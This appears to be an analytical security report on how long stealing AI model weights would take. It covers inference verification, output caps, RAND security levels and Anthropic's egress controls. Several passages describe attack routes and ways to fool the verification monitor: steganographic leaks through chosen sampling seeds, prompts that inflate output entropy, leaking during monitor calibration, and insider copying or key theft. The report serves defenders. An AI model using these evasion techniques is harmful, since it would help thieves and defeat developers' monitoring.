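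The verification server also holds a copy of the weights, so an attacker could steal them from there too. But the server needs to send very little data. If it checks 50,000 answers a day and reports one bit for each, its output can be capped at about 6 KB a day, and stealing 1 TB at that rate would take more than 400,000 years.

The server also has to run the right model. Replaying an answer only shows whether the server ran the model correctly, so it offers no protection if the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

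Random checks work only while the attacker can neither predict nor influence which answers are checked. If the verifier replays one answer in 10,000 and the attacker knows which one, the other 9,999 are unprotected. Putting f = 99.99% into the formula then gives a slowdown of 1.0001.

**Random numbers.** An attacker who can choose the random numbers used to sample tokens can make the model write a particular answer that still passes verification perfectly. Verification then adds no protection, and the attacker can hide about 0.39 bits per token in normal-looking text from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

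An attacker who can only try one seed after another gains much less. To hide ten bits in an answer this way, the server would have to generate about 1,000 versions of the answer (2^10 = 1,024). Rinberg and colleagues would limit and record retries.

The paper is inconsistent about who may choose seeds. The main text allows outside users to set them, while an appendix rules this out and advises developers not to offer the option. Letting users choose seeds is less dangerous than letting the server choose them, because users don't yet know what the stolen data contains. But users might look for seeds that produce many near-ties, which would let the server hide more data.

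The 200-fold result also assumes that customers send ordinary requests. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found that prompts designed to make the output less predictable cut the slowdown to between 60 and 118, depending on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also must calibrate their monitor on an honest server. If an intruder is already sending data during calibration, the monitor will treat the theft as normal.

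Some assumptions may favor the attacker more than real conditions do. The attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested work only if the receiver of the data can see the probabilities of the model's top candidates for each token. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these probabilities, and Google is withdrawing them for its Gemini 3 models. Without them, an attacker would have to hide the data in a way the receiver can decode from the text alone, which is slower.

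Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the receiver can calculate the model's probabilities independently, and a limit that allows for this is cautious. They consider the assumption plausible because a thief might already have stolen a smaller model from the same company, or trained an imitation that works well on a narrow range of prompts.

### Routes where size gives no protection

All of these conditions concern data that leaves through the inference service, so a thief who takes the weights another way may not have to wait.

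The simplest alternative to sending the weights over the network is to carry them out of the building. A drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, and neither an upload cap nor verification slows down the person carrying it. Redwood Research proposes searching staff at the exit and having them work in groups of five who watch one another. These measures may stop a theft, but a slowdown factor can't measure how well they work.

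Insiders may not need a drive. Developers copy, test and adjust models as part of their work, and some can reach a complete copy with valid credentials. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second carries 1 TB in a little over two hours. The cap on the inference servers doesn't apply to a copy that never passes through them. Rinberg and colleagues recommend giving each developer only the access they need, for a short time, and separating the people who train models from those who run the service.

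A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs to steal only the decryption key, which is typically 256 bits. Even with verification in place, a server could leak the key in seven 500-token answers carrying 40 bits each. The slowdown factor is still 200, because an unchecked server could send the key in 16 tokens instead of 3,200. But at 50 tokens a second, the leak takes only about a minute. Keeping the key inside hardware that uses it without revealing it would prevent this.

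Distillation avoids the problem of size because it trains a new model to imitate the original's answers. The new model usually performs much worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues. Working out the original's exact weights from its answers would be far harder. A commenter on Karvonen's post estimated that this would take about as much computing as training the original, or much less if the developer had trained a fairly small model on a very large amount of text.

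An intruder could also distil the model inside the data centre and send out only the smaller copy. Greenblatt doubted that this would be easier than training a new model elsewhere, because distillation would occupy many chips for a long time and somebody would probably notice.

Finally, an intruder can use the model without taking its weights. Greenblatt thought this was probably much less bad than losing the weights, but could still cause huge problems. The intruder only needs to send out the results. A 10,000-token report compressed to a tenth of its original size is about 16,000 bits, which would fit into 400 checked answers. A large service sends that many in a fraction of a second.

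Cankaya and colleagues regard this combination of secret computing and a very slow channel as the main risk their gateway leaves open. They propose accounting for how the chips are used, for example by monitoring traffic between machines inside the data centre. A developer could look for unexplained use in the same way, but time to exfiltrate is almost no help with this problem.

### Small files that are worth stealing

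Some valuable data is small to begin with. A private LoRA adapter of 10 to 200 MB, for example, takes between 20 minutes and seven hours to steal from a team whose traffic is capped at 0.7 GB a day. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* based the 0.7 GB figure on a rough estimate for about 20 of the author's colleagues in AI safety.

A 200-fold slowdown would turn 20 minutes into about three days and seven hours into 57 days. That could give a small team enough time to notice a theft. A large service is worse off, because even a tiny share of its traffic exceeds the size of an adapter.

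The same applies to algorithmic secrets, such as a developer's training methods. The source code may take up only a few megabytes, and a written description of one important idea may take up a few kilobytes. The following table compares such files with a full set of weights at three leak rates. One rate is for a service that sends 1 TB of text a day and leaks 0.5% of it despite verification. The other two come from the estimates for the data-centre gateway.

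| What the thief wants | Checked answers, 5 GB a day | Message timing, 20 MB a day | Faked failures, 156 bytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-byte key | Under a second | Under a second | 5 hours |
| 10 MB adapter or source code | 3 minutes | 12 hours | 175 years |
| 200 MB adapter | 58 minutes | 10 days | 3,500 years |
| 1 TB of weights | 200 days | About 135 years | 18 million years |

A developer that protects only weights can safely ignore faked failures, unless a key is enough to unlock the weights. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also warn that the slow attacks their monitor missed could still leak small secrets. The best way to protect training code is to keep it off the inference servers, which don't need it. An adapter is harder to protect because the server has to load it to answer customers.

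Adapters may also be unusually easy to copy by querying the adapted model. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang et al. used this method to train imitations of adapters for vision models, with a success rate of up to 96.6% after 10,000 queries. This worked even when the imitation used a different base model. The result isn't evidence about language models, but it is another reason, besides adapter size, to doubt a long time to exfiltrate.

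### Forcing thieves onto harder routes

Defenders reply that one measure doesn't need to block every route. Greenblatt wrote that it would be "a big win" if upload limits left only elaborate physical theft. A remote intruder can attack from another country, try repeatedly and risk little. A physical thief has to enter a guarded building or recruit someone who works there, and anyone caught can go to prison. Fewer groups can do this, and they risk more with each attempt.

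The argument is convincing if the remaining routes are harder. Suppose a thief can choose between a 41-day network theft with an 80% chance of success and an insider with a 30% chance. If verification stretches the network theft to 200 days, its chance falls to 32%, which is still the thief's best chance. Stretching it to 2,000 days would make the network theft almost hopeless, but the thief would then use the insider and still succeed 30% of the time. If a poorly guarded backup also offers a 70% chance, the first slowdown reduces the thief's best chance only from 80% to 70%, and the developer should secure the backup before slowing the network theft any further.

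## How AI developers use these estimates in security planning

A developer has to decide which thieves it wants to stop before choosing whether to secure a backup or slow down a network theft. RAND's 2024 study provides a common scale for that decision, with five security levels from SL1 to SL5.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined each level by the attackers a system could probably stop:

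| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Skilled individual hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
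| SL5 | The top institutions, in most of their top-priority operations | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

For each level, RAND also lists the minimum measures a developer would need, and each list includes everything from the levels below. To compile the lists, the experts considered 38 ways to steal weights and judged how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

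A security level covers every route to the weights, including the break-in, whereas time to exfiltrate covers only the transfer over the network. But security levels are only ranks, so they don't measure how much safer SL4 is than SL3. A developer can compare an exfiltration time of 200 days directly with the time its staff need to respond.

The time to exfiltrate also depends on the attacker's money and skill. RAND warns that another common measure, the cost of an attack, is misleading when the attacker is a state, because states reuse their hacking tools and each further attack costs them much less than the full price. An output limit is less affected by this problem, since a state with many hacking tools still has to wait for the data to pass through the cable.

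The attacker scale also works for secrets that aren't large files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines five similar levels for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Someone can pass on some of these techniques in a brief conversation, so the time to exfiltrate them is close to zero.

### Output limits within the levels

Some limits in RAND's lists imply a minimum time to exfiltrate the weights. At SL3, one option for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights is a server whose total yearly output is, for example, less than 1% of the size of the weights. At SL4, hardware limits the combined output of all network connections to, for example, 5% of that size per year. RAND says more research is needed to set this threshold more accurately.

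At these rates, sending out the full file would take at least 100 years at SL3 and 20 years at SL4. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at least ten times smaller, because models still work well at four bits per weight and a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might already be dangerous. That reduces the times to ten years at SL3 and two years at SL4.

A popular public service can't meet the SL4 limit. For a 1 TB model, the limit of 5% a year allows 137 MB a day. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day would use that up in 12 seconds, or in about two minutes if the text were compressed elevenfold. The limit is much more practical for a company's own researchers, who can do most of their work inside the protected site.

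This may explain part of what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts. Some thought output limits would protect weights extremely well and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and very harmful to that work.

RAND's example quota for researchers is also looser than its 1% target. It would allow each approved researcher 1 GB a month, with a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. One account would need more than eight years to take 100 GB, the assumed useful part of a 1 TB model, but all 50 together could take it in two months. The limit on the total therefore matters more than the limit per person, at least against an attacker who can take over many accounts.

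### Whether a slower theft reaches SL4

Rinberg and colleagues present inference verification as a way to move from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5, because it lengthens the time a hidden theft takes "from minutes and hours to days and years". RAND's lists partly support this, since output limits first apply to every connection at SL4. For a public service, limiting the hidden data in its answers is a reasonable substitute for limiting the answers themselves.

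However, a 200-fold slowdown is too small to meet the 5% limit in RAND's SL4 example. It still lets attackers steal 5 GB a day, or about 1.8 TB a year, which for a 1 TB model is more than 180% of the weights and 36 times the limit. Meeting the limit would take a slowdown factor of 7,300. The 5% figure is only illustrative, but the 200 days needed to steal the whole model at this rate is also a short time for the attackers in question, since some state-backed intruders have stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

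SL4 also requires dozens of other measures, including a stronger programme against insider threats, four independent layers of security, and confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware. RAND stresses that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. If a criminal group can reach an unguarded backup of the weights, the system falls short of SL3, however long it would take to steal them over the network. Inference verification could be one part of an SL4 system, but a long exfiltration time is not enough to meet a security level.

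### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The draft adapts a US government catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53. One of these, SC-7(10), requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test regularly whether they can. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues add that hardware should cap the data leaving each "Weight Enclave", an isolated area that holds the weights and the machines that use them. The cap should hold even if nobody detects the theft. They don't specify a number, so each organisation sets its own cap, based on the size of its model and the attackers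 it expects, to make theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales".

The acceptable exfiltration time should be years if an attacker can spend years on the theft. Suppose a developer wants a 2 TB model to resist for three years, and the attacker can compress the weights sixteenfold, to 125 GB. The cap on outbound data is then 114 MB a day, or about 57 million uncompressed tokens. That is a lot of text for a team of people to read but very little for a company running AI agents on a large scale.

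Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay under the cap:

- moving the systems that need the most data into the enclave;
- removing the model's hidden reasoning from its answers;
- sending out only combined results;
- having the protected model write high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside then carry out.

Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

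They also acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send, and call for other controls where it isn't. The SL5 network is mainly meant to protect a company that is close to automating its own AI research, when internal use may be worth more than sales. The network has no connection to the outside world and serves no public users, so the draft avoids the hardest problem for time to exfiltrate, which is protecting a model that sends customers a terabyte of answers every day.

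### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic has limited outgoing data since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as preliminary and experimental, unlike most of the other new controls, which follow established practice.

The company gave three reasons for the limits. To set them, it had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. The limits would also help it prepare in case it had to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

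The second reason is Schwartau's rule that protection should last longer than it takes to detect and respond to an attack. But Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how low the limits were or how long a theft would take, so outsiders can't tell how close it was to meeting this rule.

ASL-3 covers roughly the same attackers as SL3, including organised criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It also covers state-sponsored groups if they use broad, untargeted methods. ASL-3 doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined in February 2026 as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 doesn't exclude these insiders, so ASL-3 is weaker against insiders.

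The same document, the first of Anthropic's regular risk reports, lists egress controls first among ten notable protections for the weights. Anthropic says these controls make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than the goal from 2025. It added that stopping states and sophisticated insiders would need more investment in security than it had made so far.

That month, Anthropic also changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind the ASL levels. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). One reason was RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and that achieving it will probably require help from national security agencies. A new public roadmap includes "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of information security, but its goals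 aren't binding.

Anthropic's second risk report, from August, again lists ten controls, including the limits on outgoing data, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the controls from the public version without showing which six. Readers therefore can't know whether the limits on outgoing data have exceptions, and even an exception for 1% of the traffic would cap the slowdown factor at 100.

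The August report also gives reasons to expect weight theft to become harder to prevent. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Stealing the weights also becomes comparatively more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to copy or misuse its models in other ways.

Some of Anthropic's other changes make estimates of time to exfiltrate more reliable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme that began in April, after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Blocking by default closes connections that nobody had thought to limit. If those connections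 stayed open, the calculated time could be far too long.

### The dispute over Anthropic's own standard

Critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets even the ASL-3 standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic had committed to resisting corporate espionage teams. The post interprets this as including teams at those companies, which Anthropic probably couldn't stop.

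Someone replying from Anthropic's side said their personal impression was that the company was meeting the standard, including against partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights. They and the critic still disagreed about who at a cloud company counts as authorised. If its executives do, Anthropic could treat them as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard doesn't cover. The critic thought this left out people with the motive and opportunity to take the weights.

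Anthropic's models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the company needs a separate estimate of time to exfiltrate for each and should base its security planning on the shortest. If a cloud company's staff can change the cap on outbound data or reach the machines behind it, the estimate doesn't apply to theft by those staff.

### Other developers and the law

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its first scaling policy in 2023. Security staff from several developers have also helped with the research on output limits. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and several people at Anthropic, without implying that they endorse the whole draft. One of them, Keri Warr of Anthropic, also co-wrote the inference verification paper by Rinberg and colleagues.

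Governments have started to require developers of the most advanced models to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act as examples. A published framework can show which attackers a developer is planning for, but outsiders also need the underlying figures to check an estimated time to exfiltrate.

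### Working backwards from a response window

A developer can start with the time its staff need to notice a theft and stop it, and calculate how much data it can afford to leak. The slowdown factor it needs is

S = U × T / (W × c)

where

- U is the amount of text the service sends out per day;
- T is the response window in days, which the theft has to outlast;
- W is the size of the weights;
- c is the compression ratio the thief can achieve.

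Suppose the weights take up 2 TB, the thief can compress them sixteenfold, and the response window is 30 days. The thief then needs to send out 125 GB, which takes 30 days if about 4.2 GB leaks per day. If the service sends out 1 TB of text a day, the slowdown factor S needed to hold leaks to that rate is 1 × 30 / (2 × 1/16) = 240.

Each row below changes one of these inputs:

| Change | Leak allowed per day | Slowdown factor needed |
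|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 GB | 240 |
| Weights take up 1 TB | 2.1 GB | 480 |
| Weights take up 10 TB | 21 GB | 48 |
| Thief can't compress the weights | 67 GB | 15 |
| Thief compresses them 7.1-fold | 9.4 GB | 107 |
| Response window of 14 days | 8.9 GB | 112 |
| Response window of 122 days | 1.0 GB | 976 |
| Service sends out 10 TB a day | 4.2 GB | 2,400 |

The best measured result for inference verification is a factor of 200, slightly short of 240. With a factor of 200, the theft would take 25 days, and the staff would be five days too late. In tests, prompts designed to make the model's output less predictable cut the factor to between 60 and 118. An attacker who also used such prompts would finish the theft in about 7 to 15 days.

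A leak of 4.2 GB a day corresponds to 0.067 hidden bits per token. This is a 240-fold slowdown if the baseline is a thief who fills all the traffic with weights, but only a sixfold slowdown if the baseline is a thief who imitates the model's normal text. A developer should therefore set its target in gigabytes a day or bits per token, which don't depend on the baseline.

The 4.2 GB also has to cover any traffic that the developer leaves unchecked. If that traffic is 1 GB a day, the slowdown factor needed for the answers rises to about 315.

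The example assumes that the 2 TB file stores each weight in 16 bits. If it uses four bits instead, the model has four trillion parameters, and a copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight takes up 575 GB. The developer can then let up to 19 GB leak a day and needs a slowdown factor of only 52. Developers should therefore start from the number of parameters and the fewest bits per weight at which a copy still works.

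To catch most thefts before they finish, developers need to plan for more than the median detection time, because about half of thefts take longer than that to detect. If the chance of detection is the same every day, a median of 14 days leaves 23% of thefts undetected after 30 days. Catching 95% of thefts before they finish would require each theft to take at least 61 days, which means a slowdown factor of 484. For spies, whose median detection time is 122 days, the theft would have to take about 530 days, which means a factor of over 4,200. These figures leave out the time needed to respond after detection.

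An incident at Anthropic shows how different detection and response times can be. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was restricted at the time. According to ai.rud.is, they could reach that model for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody accessed any weights, and one incident can't establish a typical response window, but a team with similar times would gain far more from faster detection than from a faster response.

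Even with inference verification, a thief who is willing to be discovered could use the full 1 TB of daily traffic to send out the 125 GB copy in three hours. If the developer compresses its text elevenfold and caps the traffic at 90 GB a day, the theft takes 33 hours. The plan therefore needs two response windows, because the developer has to respond before the theft finishes in both cases. The traffic cap has to allow a window of hours for an obvious theft, and verification has to allow weeks or months for a hidden one.

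### What an outsider would need to check the answer

Only the developer can measure most of these inputs, since they depend on its own model, servers and staff. To let someone else check the result, it would have to provide the following:

| Input | How the developer can measure it | What a reviewer would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest usable copy | Compress its own model, repair it and test it on difficult tasks | Number of parameters, and test scores at each level of compression |
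| Outgoing data | Count it on every connection, at every cloud provider | Daily totals, the cap, and who can raise it |
| Hidden data per token | Replay answers from its own servers | Bits per token, and the share of traffic that the check covers |
| Response window | Stage thefts without warning the security team | Time until the team stopped each one, including those it missed |

The staged thefts would probably be the most informative of these, because few developers will have enough real thefts to study. They also fit existing guidance, since SC-7(10) calls for exfiltration tests and RAND's SL4 list includes both automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. But a test covers only the methods its designers think of, so it could make the response window look shorter than it would be against an unfamiliar attack.

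A developer has good reasons not to publish all of this. The size of its model and its traffic are commercially sensitive, and a thief who knew the exact detection thresholds could stay below them. The developer can instead state the daily leak as a share of the smallest usable copy. In the example, outsiders could work out from "at most a thirtieth per day" that a theft takes at least 30 days, without learning that the model is 2 TB or that the service sends out 1 TB of text a day.

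A reviewer with confidential access could then check the inputs. Anthropic's current policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, with few or no redactions. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models didn't yet require such a review, although it was running trials. The policy asks for reviewers who know AI safety research well, but checking a time to exfiltrate would also require someone who can inspect a network and find connections the developer forgot to count. The review would have to be repeated as traffic grows and new models replace old ones. If traffic doubled, the developer in the example would need a slowdown factor of 480 to keep the time to exfiltrate at 30 days.
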